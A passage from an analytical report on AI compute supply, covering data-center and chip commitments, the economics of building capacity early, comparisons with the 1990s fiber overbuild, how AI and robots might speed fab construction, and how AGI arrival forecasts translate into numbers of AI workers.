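| OpenAI's PORTS-Pike campus, Ohio | 8 GW | Development agreement, in stages through 2032 |

About 85% of the capacity in the table doesn't exist yet. The table leaves out 1.6 GW that Heffernan also lists as running at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. That would be about three years ahead of the date Epoch AI gave in 2025, and it is hard to reconcile with Fitzgerald's report that Meta starts paying rent on its Louisiana project in 2029.

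Contracts are firmer commitments than announcements. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has promised to buy $924.4 billion of goods and services over the coming years, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights. That is more than four times its planned investment for 2026. Alphabet has also signed $130.5 billion of data-center and energy leases that have not started. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers reached $390 billion in October, up from $119 billion six months earlier.

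Adding these totals together would count some hardware more than once, because Nvidia buys memory to put into accelerators, which cloud companies then buy. The commitments also cover several years and are not money already spent (Hardwareluxx, *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*, 2026).

A signed contract can bind the parties for less than its full term. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX until June 2029 for nearly $29.5 billion, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

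OpenAI's compute plan is less firm than any of these. In February it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion. In July, Hess's *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (2026) put the projection through 2030 at $750 billion, while Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reported $856 billion from a presentation that same month. Some of the plan is already being built. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Abilene campus is nearly finished, that a second gigawatt-scale campus in Texas has all its permits and is receiving Nvidia's newest racks, and that OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle takes effect in 2027.

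Other parts of the plan became less certain in November, when candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won elections in Texas, Georgia and Ohio. OpenAI's executives discussed whether to revise the capacity they expect in 2027 but had announced no cuts. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said some projects might be delayed, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres* (2026). The article also cites a count of at least 45 American projects, worth $68 billion, that local opposition disrupted in the second quarter.

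### Why the capacity might be ready

The large cloud companies can pay for most of the buildout from their existing businesses. In the first nine months of 2026, the four biggest spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment and took in $498 billion from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Demand for computing is also growing fast. Microsoft's cloud revenue rose 48% in a year and Google's more than doubled. Google has $561 billion in signed cloud contracts that it has yet to fulfill, and it expects to earn more than 55% of that within two years (ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026)).

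In those nine months, the four companies also used up the cash flow that could have funded further growth in investment. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over after investing. Alphabet's investment in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). The companies will have to fund further increases through borrowing, new shares or faster revenue growth. Investors have not been enthusiastic, and Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after those results.

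Some current orders for AI hardware depend on investors who expect much larger revenue later. OpenAI, for example, expects $105 billion in revenue in 2027, triple its 2026 revenue, but still expects to burn $40 billion in cash that year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). By December it was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier aiming for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion (Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*). Suppliers also use their own credit to support customers. Nvidia is backing the PORTS-Pike campus, which will serve OpenAI, with $105 billion of credit support, and Alphabet has given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. These arrangements speed up construction, but one customer's failure could hurt several of the companies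 doing the building.

Owners can also switch chips from training to running AI workers. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its first Colossus cluster to train its own models. Anthropic now rents all of it, more than 220,000 GPUs, for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI put the hardware for the cluster's second phase at nearly $10 billion. Even if the whole cluster cost twice that, the rent would cover the hardware in about 16 months, before electricity and other running costs. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* estimates that about two-thirds of the world's compute in 2026 already goes to running models instead of training them. OpenAI split its compute evenly between the two in 2025, which suggests that the share is lower at the leading labs. Where the share is two-thirds, switching every remaining chip would add only 50% to the compute that runs models.

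Competition pushes companies to order earlier than they otherwise would. OpenAI raised its compute plan partly to give its models an edge while rivals were competing for the same supply. In April, Amazon said customers had already reserved a significant part of the capacity of Trainium4, an AI chip due in 2027. When supply is short, a company that waits for proof of demand joins the queue behind earlier buyers and still has to wait for capacity to be built. This gives companies a strong reason to reserve chips two years ahead, but a weaker reason to pay for a fab that opens in five years, because few rivals are doing so.

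### Why it might not

Investors may instead expand in stages, as Epoch AI expects, because the returns are uncertain. Multiplying compute by a thousand at once would cost at least a thousand times as much, so an investor who overestimated the returns would lose an enormous sum. If investors build in tenfold steps, the hardware lag starts again at each step, and the final expansion won't begin until a system close to human-level AI has sold well.

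Epoch AI also gives a reason to doubt its argument. Investors have to wait for deployment only if they have no other way to predict what a larger system will earn. Better benchmarks, or a reliable rule connecting compute to economic output, would let them commit sooner. Spending since 2025 partly supports this objection, because the four largest spenders nearly doubled their investment in a year without pausing between steps. But they were expanding to serve customers who were already waiting, which is different from building for AI workers that don't exist yet.

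The commitments also run out too soon to pay for new fabs. Tom's Hardware gives Nvidia's schedule by financial year, which ends in late January.

| Period | Nvidia's supply commitments |
|---|---|
| Rest of the year to January 2027 | $69 billion |
| Year to January 2028 | $203 billion |
| Year to January 2029 | $92 billion |
| Later | $26 billion |

A fab begun in late 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031, a period for which Nvidia has made almost no purchase commitments. Its existing commitments do give suppliers a reason to fill fabs they already have or are finishing, and may help more with parts whose production takes less time to expand. Taiwan's Kinsus, for example, will raise the capacity it reserves for Nvidia's substrates, the boards underneath packaged chips, to more than 3.5 times its current level. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the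 company might also pay suppliers in advance so they could expand faster.

TSMC's capital spending rose in dollars but fell from about half of its sales in 2022 to a third in 2026, according to *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. Suppliers have some reason to be cautious. Deloitte counts more than $122 billion of orders, backlogs and expected sales of AI equipment at five server companies, but warns that customers could cancel.

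The assets companies would have to build early also have very different lifespans. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its data centers to last between seven and 40. Servers and networking equipment made up 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. At Microsoft, short-lived assets such as GPUs made up about 75% of capital spending, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 张. If Microsoft were preparing for demand several years away, spending a growing share on buildings and power and buying chips last would make more sense. Its spending looks more like that of a company trying to serve customers now, though it also leases buildings that other companies construct.

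### A break-even chance for building early

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on inference capacity three years before it expects AI that can do most jobs. A rival waits and orders the same capacity when that AI arrives. If the AI comes on time, the early builder earns an extra $60 billion a year after running costs for the three years until the rival's hardware is ready. Both companies eventually pay for the hardware, so its price doesn't affect the difference between them. If demand for the capacity never comes, the early builder recovers 40% of its money and loses $60 billion, while the rival loses nothing.

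With p as the chance that the demand comes, building early pays on average when

p × $180 billion > (1 − p) × $60 billion

That is true for any p above 25%.

Servers make up about 60% of the cost of a gigawatt site, so the company would recover roughly 40% if its buildings and power equipment kept all their value and its servers kept none. The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions. The 8% interest rate is in the range that Oracle paid on its November debt, and the company pays it for three years in either outcome.

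| Case | Loss if demand fails | Extra earnings if it comes | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $60 billion | $180 billion | 25% |
| The company recovers only 10% | $90 billion | $180 billion | 33% |
| It borrows the money at 8% | $84 billion | $156 billion | 35% |
| Rivals also build early, which halves the extra earnings | $60 billion | $90 billion | 40% |
| Its head start lasts one year | $60 billion | $60 billion | 50% |

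The decision to build early depends on the probability that demand arrives while the hardware is still useful. An investor might be 90% sure that human-level AI will arrive eventually but only 20% sure that it will arrive within the next few years. Under the starting assumptions, that investor should wait.

A company could also build only the parts that take longest, spending $40 billion on the buildings and power and ordering the chips when the AI arrives. If demand fails and those parts lose a quarter of their value, the company loses $10 billion. If the AI arrives and the chips take a year to come, the company still gets two years of extra earnings, or $120 billion, so the break-even chance is only 8%. Deloitte's lead times of four to 13 months for the scarcest components make a one-year wait plausible for one buyer. The plan would not work if every company followed it, because TSMC would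 not have enough chip orders to build the fabs.

A positive expected return isn't enough to justify building early if a loss would bankrupt the company. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the third quarter and could absorb a $60 billion loss. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, so the same loss could bankrupt it unless new investors stepped in. Its lenders and landlords bear part of that risk, so they ask for guarantees from Nvidia or Alphabet.

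### The fiber overbuild

In the late 1990s, American telecom companies built networks for internet traffic that many of them expected to double every few months, but it was doubling about once a year. By widely cited estimates, customers were using less than 5% of the new fiber in the early 2000s. Traffic that doubles once a year takes more than four years to grow 20-fold, so the glut would have lasted years even if nothing else had changed. Engineers had also found ways to send many colors of light down one strand, which let each strand carry far more data.

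Prices for network capacity collapsed, and many of the builders failed. Global Crossing, which had laid cables around the world, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, listing about $22 billion in assets. A Singaporean company later bought a majority stake for $250 million. WorldCom filed that July. The owners of those networks recovered far less than the 40% of their money assumed in the break-even example. If owners recover only 5%, the break-even chance rises to about 35%.

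The fiber was still in the ground when online video took off in the mid-2000s, so companies could buy capacity cheaply without waiting for new trenches. The overbuild had removed most of the lag for users, but suppliers fared worse. Telecom investment fell by more than half within about three years, and Corning, the largest maker of optical fiber, mothballed a major plant in North Carolina.

AI chips would not stay usable as long as fiber did. How many survive a bust depends on what makes them fail. Suppose the compute stock grows 1.95-fold a year for three years, and companies then buy no chips for three years. At the 30% annual wear that *GATE* assumes, a third of the chips would be left. If every chip instead lasts exactly six years, as in Google's accounts, about 87% would still work, because most chips in a fast-growing stock are young. After five years without purchases, the shares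 would be 17% and 49%. A delay of two or three years might therefore do little damage to the stock, if the owners could afford to keep the chips running. A delay of ten years would leave only buildings, power connections and fabs.

The chip market in 2026 doesn't look like the fiber market of 2001. Customers are using nearly all the working chips, and even old chips have become more expensive to rent. Better software could still create a glut, much as better use of each strand did with fiber. Meta, for example, expects to cut the cost of running its Muse model more than tenfold within a year. If demand grew more slowly than efficiency, owners would have spare chips and lose money, even though the same improvement would let the existing chips run more AI workers at the threshold.

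### The compute stock at the threshold

The sooner human-level AI arrives, the less investors can expand the hardware stock in anticipation of it. Companies have already placed most of the orders that will determine the stock over the next three years. If the stock grows 1.95-fold a year, the middle of the range from past buildouts, it will be about seven times its end-2026 size at the start of 2030. If human-level AI arrived before then, the stock would have grown along roughly that path, whatever investors now decide.

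If human-level AI arrives at the start of 2032, orders placed from 2027 onward can change how much computing capacity is added in the last two years before it. The table compares four paths. With early anticipation, companies order as much as they can plausibly pay for, and the stock of computing capacity grows 2.2-fold a year. With partial anticipation, it keeps growing 1.95-fold a year. With no anticipation, companies build only for the products they already sell, and growth slows to 1.7-fold a year. In the fourth path, investors expect human-level AI in 2030, it doesn't come, and companies stop buying chips for two years.

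The table assumes that the middle stock could run 100 million AI workers on the arrival date. That would be true if half the chips ran AI workers for eight-hour days and each worker needed about four times the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The target is a billion workers. After arrival, growth continues at its previous rate for three years and then rises to 2.2-fold. In the bust case, chipmakers return to their 2029 output for those three years.

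| Anticipation | Stock at arrival, compared with the end of 2026 | AI workers at arrival | Gap with no software gains | Gap with threefold software gains a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 36 times | 127 million | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| Partial | 28 times | 100 million | 3.4 years | 1.3 years |
| None | 21 times | 76 million | 4.2 years | 1.6 years |
| Early, then a bust | 7 times | 25 million | 6.5 years | 2.6 years |

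Anticipating human-level AI early, rather than not at all, shortens the gap by 1.6 years without software gains and by half a year with them. The effect is modest because companies are already building fast for present customers, and because money and construction limit how much faster they could build. A bust shortly before arrival leaves a longer gap than never anticipating human-level AI at all. The gap would be longer still if chipmakers closed fabs or dismissed the engineers who run them, since the table assumes that chipmakers can return to full output at once.

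The evidence from late 2026 best fits partial anticipation. Companies have reserved chips about two years ahead, and power and buildings as far out as 2032, but they have made few binding promises to buy what new fabs would produce after 2029. This suggests that when the threshold is reached, the buildings and power for a larger stock of chips will be partly ready, but most of the fab lag will still be ahead.

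## How far AI and robots could shorten construction

If companies only partly anticipate human-level AI, most of the fab lag will still be ahead when it arrives. Today's lead times are based on human engineers, planners and building crews. AI that can do most jobs could lay out factories, schedule construction and trace defects on wafers, and later it could control robots that do the physical work. The extra chips would let owners run more AI workers, which could speed up the next round of building. If this feedback is strong, a forecast that uses today's lead times will put the substitution date too late.

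### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, splits the feedback into three loops. Each has a time lag before one round of improvements can contribute to the next.

| Loop | What AI improves | Time lag | Chance the loop alone would accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and ways of using runtime compute | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% |
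| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing processes in existing fabs | Many months, to adapt the fabs and make a stock of new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building and running fabs | Years, to build new fabs | 80% |

A feedback loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. For software, the central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so acceleration is about as likely as not. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in robot design pushes the number of output doublings per input doubling above one. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

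Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first and chip production last. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI labs have all the data on how their own staff do it. Chip engineers work outside those labs and pass on much of their knowledge in person, which leaves less for an AI to learn from. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced more slowly than other areas of AI.

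Each loop changes a different term in the deployment-gap formula. Software research raises s, and better chip technology raises h without new fabs. Only the chip-production loop shortens the wait for new fabs, and it probably starts last.

Better chip designs also take time to have a large effect. Fabs can start making a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist. They base this on Nvidia's AI revenue, which had been doubling about once a year. But the compute stock tripled in 2025, and at that pace it doubles in under eight months.

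### Ten times the output from human workers

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that Forethought itself calls rough, extends the argument from chips to all physical production. Its first stage needs no robots. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, AI would watch what they do and advise them in real time, and it would also plan the work of whole factories. The note estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three factors:

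- Better-directed workers would produce about 2 times as much. American laborers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Better-run firms would produce about 3 times as much, because top firms are about that much more productive than the average firm.
- Office workers who lose their jobs to AI would move into manual work, which could double the manual workforce.

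The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that output could grow this much within a few years.

The factor of 3 for better-run firms looks too high. In a later calculation, described below, the best tenth of American manufacturing plants produce at least 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and better management, research, computing and worker education explain only about a third of the differences between plants. If AI eliminated that third, output would rise by about 12%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the factor of 3 is for output per worker, which varies more between firms than output per unit of all inputs. But a chip fab depends much more on its machines than on its workers, so the 12% figure is the better guide for fabs.

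Tenfold output also requires equipment. A crew that pours concrete by hand might work much faster with good instructions, but a lithography machine already running at full capacity can't. AI direction would therefore help most with buildings, cabling and cooling, which are not the slowest steps in expanding chip production.

### Factories that double every year

In the next stage the note describes, robots replace the human workers and then build more robots and factories. Forethought estimates that the number of robots could at first double about once a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. The estimate comes from two calculations and assumes today's physical technology and unlimited AI to control the machines.

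One estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints "billions"). If they had made only new factories and machines, they would have doubled their capital in about two years. Forethought assumes that AI control would make this two to four times faster, which gives a doubling time of a year or less.

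The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and matches the most productive people would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then halves it because AI would replace the expensive human engineers and managers.

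The main text of Forethought's note gives a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix ends with a less definite "a few years, rather than months or decades". This difference matters a lot for the deployment gap, because three doublings take three years at one doubling a year and nine years at one every three years.

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her report), has since made a more careful estimate. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. With all output reinvested, the equation is

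x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry, and g is the growth rate. A gives the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output, D gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and B gives the capital that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. The largest g that satisfies the equation, called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest that an economy using these methods can keep growing. Reaching it requires machinery to make up 17% of output, compared with 1% today.

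The table adds Binder's assumptions one at a time, with plants running around the clock apart from maintenance.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and chips replace labor at a cost | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining costs double and other energy replaces fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Buildings take an average of six months to become useful, and equipment one month | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
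| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows production methods to change and gets a doubling time of four to eight months before accounting for consumption. For example, companies would no longer need offices, and they could use cheap machines that wear out quickly or bring back older methods that used more labor and less equipment.

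### Why fabs may not follow the average

Binder's result is an average over the whole economy. Fabs take much longer to build than most factories, so the delay matters more for them. In the series, Binder gives a simplified formula for one industry that reinvests everything:

g = c × e^(−g × τ)

where c is the new capital that a unit of working capital produces in a year, and τ (tau) is the average delay between spending money on capacity and using it. This is usually shorter than the construction time, because companies pay in installments. The table shows how long capacity takes to double for two values of c.

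| Average delay | c = 0.8 | c = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years | 0.4 years |
| 6 months | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 3 years | 2.2 years | 1.6 years |

With a three-year delay, making factories twice as productive shortens the doubling time by only about a quarter. Cutting the delay to one year shortens it more. AI that designs more productive factories but can't get them running sooner would therefore increase the chip supply less than the economy-wide figures suggest.

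In a discussion under the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that advanced chips could easily be the main bottleneck, because they are very complex to make and have long lead times. Binder doubted it, since chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs and companies could order more capacity to make up for delays. But he said he hadn't investigated it in detail, and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector. This is a serious gap in a forecast of AI workers, because steel and construction could double every year while chip output lagged far behind.

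### The argument from physical time

An engineer who develops AI for one of Samsung's American fabs was much more pessimistic in 2025. The engineer estimated that if AI could immediately do all office work at ten times human speed, advanced chip capacity would grow by 16.8% to 18.2% a year instead of 14%. That growth rate is 20–30% higher, but after three years capacity would be only 8–11% larger than otherwise. The engineer expected little additional gain even if capable humanoid robots arrived at the same time.

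The argument is that many steps in chipmaking take a fixed amount of physical time:

- Assembling an EUV lithography machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine with its installation in the fab.
- Concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength.
- Some equipment has to run for weeks or months before certain faults appear.
- A wafer can take months to pass through thousands of steps.
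- Raising the yield of the most advanced chips has historically taken one to two years.

Yield is the hardest of these to speed up. A change at one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later, and some defects appear only when the fab runs at high volume. Engineers therefore have to make real wafers, examine them, adjust the process and try again. A wafer takes about 90 days to pass through the fab, so one to two years allows four to eight full rounds. AI might need fewer rounds because it could analyze each one almost instantly and choose better experiments. It can also test some steps separately, as engineers already do, but it would still have to wait for finished wafers to see how the whole process performs.

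The engineer puts ASML's output at about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is right, since ASML (2026) reports an EUV capacity of around 65 for 2026. The quarterly figure probably counts all of the company's machines, since ASML sold 66 new lithography systems of all types in the third quarter of 2025.

If ASML goes ahead with both 30% increases described earlier, it will be able to make about 110 EUV machines in 2028. The engineer said that growth from 65 to more than 200 within two years, with AI's help, would be a reason to reconsider. Ordinary demand may produce about a third of that growth. So current output partly reflects how much ASML and its suppliers chose to invest, and human-level AI could lead them to invest more by removing doubts about future demand.

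The engineer's argument is most convincing for the next two or three years. New fabs take longer than that to build and ramp up, so neither AI nor robots could add much output from them in that time. Davidson and colleagues also estimate a lag of years for new fabs. The main disagreement is about what happens after five or ten years, and the engineer's 20–30% figure is little evidence about that period. The engineer admits it is a guess, and it covers only manufacturing capacity, not better chip designs or software.

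### How much a faster build would save

If a share f of a project can't be hurried and everything else goes k times faster, then

new time = old time × (f + (1 − f) / k)

Suppose a fab takes four years to build, 40% of that time can't be shortened, and AI does the rest ten times faster. The fixed part takes 1.6 years and the rest takes 0.24, so the fab takes about 1.8 years. Even if the rest took no time, the fab would still take 1.6 years.

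| Share of a four-year build that can't be hurried | Rest goes 3 times faster | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 40% | 2.4 years | 1.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 60% | 2.9 years | 2.6 years | 2.4 years |

40% is a reasonable guess. A month for concrete, three or four months to install the machines, a year of yield improvement and a three-month wafer run add up to 19 or 20 months, or about 40% of four years. If AI halved the time spent on yield, the share would fall below 30%. Binder is more optimistic in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, assuming that AI would remove all regulatory delays and make most production cycles, including the 90-day wafer cycle, three times faster. Nobody has yet shown that a fab can run that much faster.

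The table uses the response-lag formula to calculate how a faster build would change the deployment gap. As in the earlier example, it assumes that hardware grows 2.2-fold a year until the extra orders arrive and fourfold a year afterwards.

| Increase in AI workers | Software gains | Gap with a four-year lag | Gap with a 1.8-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | None | 5.0 years | 4.1 years |
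| 100-fold | Threefold a year | 2.4 years | 2.3 years |
| 1,000-fold | None | 6.7 years | 5.8 years |
| 1,000-fold | Threefold a year | 3.7 years | 3.2 years |

Cutting the lag by more than half shortens the gap by about 11 months if software doesn't improve. With threefold software gains, the same cut saves two months for the smaller target and five for the larger one. Faster construction could also raise the later growth rate above fourfold, which would save more time, especially for large targets.

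### Colossus

People sometimes build much faster than usual without advanced AI. In 2024 xAI built its Colossus data center in Memphis, with 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, and by the companies' account training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. It doubled the number of GPUs in another 92 days. Sites of that size usually take one to two years. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which Binder uses as a benchmark, took 168 days.

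Much of what Colossus needed already existed. xAI moved into an empty former Electrolux factory, so it didn't have to put up a building. Nvidia was already producing the GPUs, and server makers could supply liquid-cooled racks. The local grid could provide only a small part of the power at first, so xAI brought in mobile gas turbines and later used Tesla batteries to steady the supply. Environmental groups objected that the turbines were running without air permits.

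The 122 days therefore measure how fast a determined company can convert a building and install equipment that others have made. They don't include the years TSMC spent building the fabs that made the GPUs. Other companies can copy parts of the method, but the supply of rental turbines and empty factories near gas pipelines is limited.

If every data center took 122 days to build, as Colossus did, the tenfold expansion worked out earlier would still take 3.5 to almost 6 years, because the fabs are the bottleneck. But Colossus does suggest that a company can remove most of the waiting time in an ordinary project if it plans well, pays for speed and doesn't wait for a permanent grid connection. AI planners might make this normal practice.

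### Evidence so far

There is little public evidence that AI or robots have shortened construction or raised fab yields in 2025 and 2026. Fabs already use AI to look for defects, but chipmakers keep their yields secret, so outsiders can't tell how much it helps.

The clearest published gains are in software and chip design. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests algorithms, had found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future AI chip. These gains are useful but small, since a compute stock that triples in a year grows by 0.7% in a little over two days.

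Construction has a poor record of turning new technology into speed. By one estimate, output per worker in American construction was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, even though builders had gained computers and design software. Permits and local opposition may be part of the reason, and better software doesn't remove them.

Lead times haven't improved either. New fabs still take years, and the wait for EUV machines has grown since 2025. AI may have sped up individual tasks, but so far it has mainly lengthened lead times by adding to demand.

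### Robots have to be built first

Robots can't speed up construction until factories have made enough of them, and those factories need machines, parts and power. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this buildup across 71 sectors, starting from today's American economy and holding current consumption fixed. With plants running around the clock and no construction delays, energy output takes 2.4 years to double after full automation. With construction delays averaging about four to six months, it takes about four years. The next doubling takes about two more years, because by then the economy makes far more machinery.

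The robot population starts near zero, passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid each other for machinery and construction workers. Chipmakers would have to compete for the same machinery and workers, so fabs could become slower or more expensive to build just after human-level AI arrives.

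Robots would also use chips. A robot that needed as much computation as a brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would use all of an H100's peak 16-bit capacity while it worked. Twenty million such robots would need at least as many H100-equivalents as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Robots may need far less computation than a brain, since specialized AI already does many tasks with little. But until the chip supply grows, some of the compute that controls robots will be taken from other AI workers.

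The slow doubling of the energy supply is a smaller problem for AI than it looks. AI chips drew 10 to 13 GW at the end of 2025, well under 1% of the world's electricity, so data centers could grow many times over by taking power from other users. They would still need transformers and grid connections.

Tens of thousands of capable robots could be enough to build TSMC's nearly 20 plants. A large fab site employs roughly 10,000 construction workers at its peak, so the plants might need 200,000 people if they all peaked together. A robot working around the clock puts in the hours of about four people, so 50,000 robots working at human speed could do the work. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and if production keeps doubling every six months, they will make more than 50,000 in 2026. Today's robots can't do most of this work, but if AI could control them well enough, there would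 soon be enough of them for the fabs. Their owners would decide whether to use them there, and might earn more by having them build other robots.

Even then, robots would arrive too late for much of the first round of building. Suppose human-level AI arrives at the start of 2032 and companies order new fabs at once. If adapting robots to construction sites and proving them reliable takes a year or two, they would start work in 2033 or 2034, when human crews would already be finishing the first of those fabs. The robots could help install the equipment and build the later fabs, but they would have their full effect only on fabs begun after 2034, whose chips would reach data centers in the second half of the 2030s.

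## Turning a forecast arrival date into a date for large-scale labor substitution

The deployment-gap formula starts from an arrival date, and published arrival dates range from 2027 to the next century. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving. The rest comes from forecasters predicting the dates of different events. The choice of event matters because it determines how many AI workers there could be on the arrival date.

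### What each forecast dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the most exact definitions. Its Automated Coder must match the output of a company's entire human coding staff using 5% of the company's compute. Its Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also choose and interpret experiments as well as the company's best researcher, using 1% of the compute. Both definitions limit how much compute the AI can use, but the staff it must replace is a few thousand people at most.

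Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is the milestone closest to AI that can do most jobs. It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI compute.

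That clause sets a minimum number of AI workers. By a common estimate, people could do about 37% of American jobs from home. That is roughly 60 million jobs, and a tenth of them is 6 million. If the United States has three-quarters of the world's AI chips, half of the world's chips could run at least 8 million AI workers on the arrival date. If the clause refers to the smaller compute stock of late 2025, when the group published it, the minimum at the start of 2028 would be nearly six times higher.

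The group's forecasts change quickly. At the end of 2025, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of late 2029 for the Automated Coder. His median moved to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026). In November, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) forecast that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

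Outsiders can't check much of that evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts as proprietary. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is more skeptical, citing data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's tests predict.

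Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* collects forecasts of when the first general AI system will be announced. A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers settles the question, and the date is when somebody first describes the system in public. The criteria include a two-hour conversation in text, images and audio with judges who try to expose the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car. A single system in a laboratory would be enough, however much it cost to run. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria. The median Metaculus forecast was September 2032 in a March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 by July.

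The latest dates come from a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites. Respondents estimated when machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people, but were told to ignore adoption. The median was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. A 69-year difference between the answers to two such similar questions is a reason to give neither much weight.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Cost or quantity in the definition |
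|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | One company's coders, on 5% of its compute |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | SAR | Probably 2027 | One company's researchers, on 1% of its compute |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Any 10% of US remote jobs, on half of US AI compute |
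| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Neither |
| Survey of AI academics, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | Cost only |
| Survey of AI academics, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 2116 | Cost only |

Anthropic's own forecast includes a larger quantity of AI labor. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* uses the definition of "powerful AI" in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, where the hardware that trained the model can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. That makes at least tens of millions of AI workers. Redwood Research thought the forecast was unlikely to come true.

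### How many AI workers "large-scale" must mean

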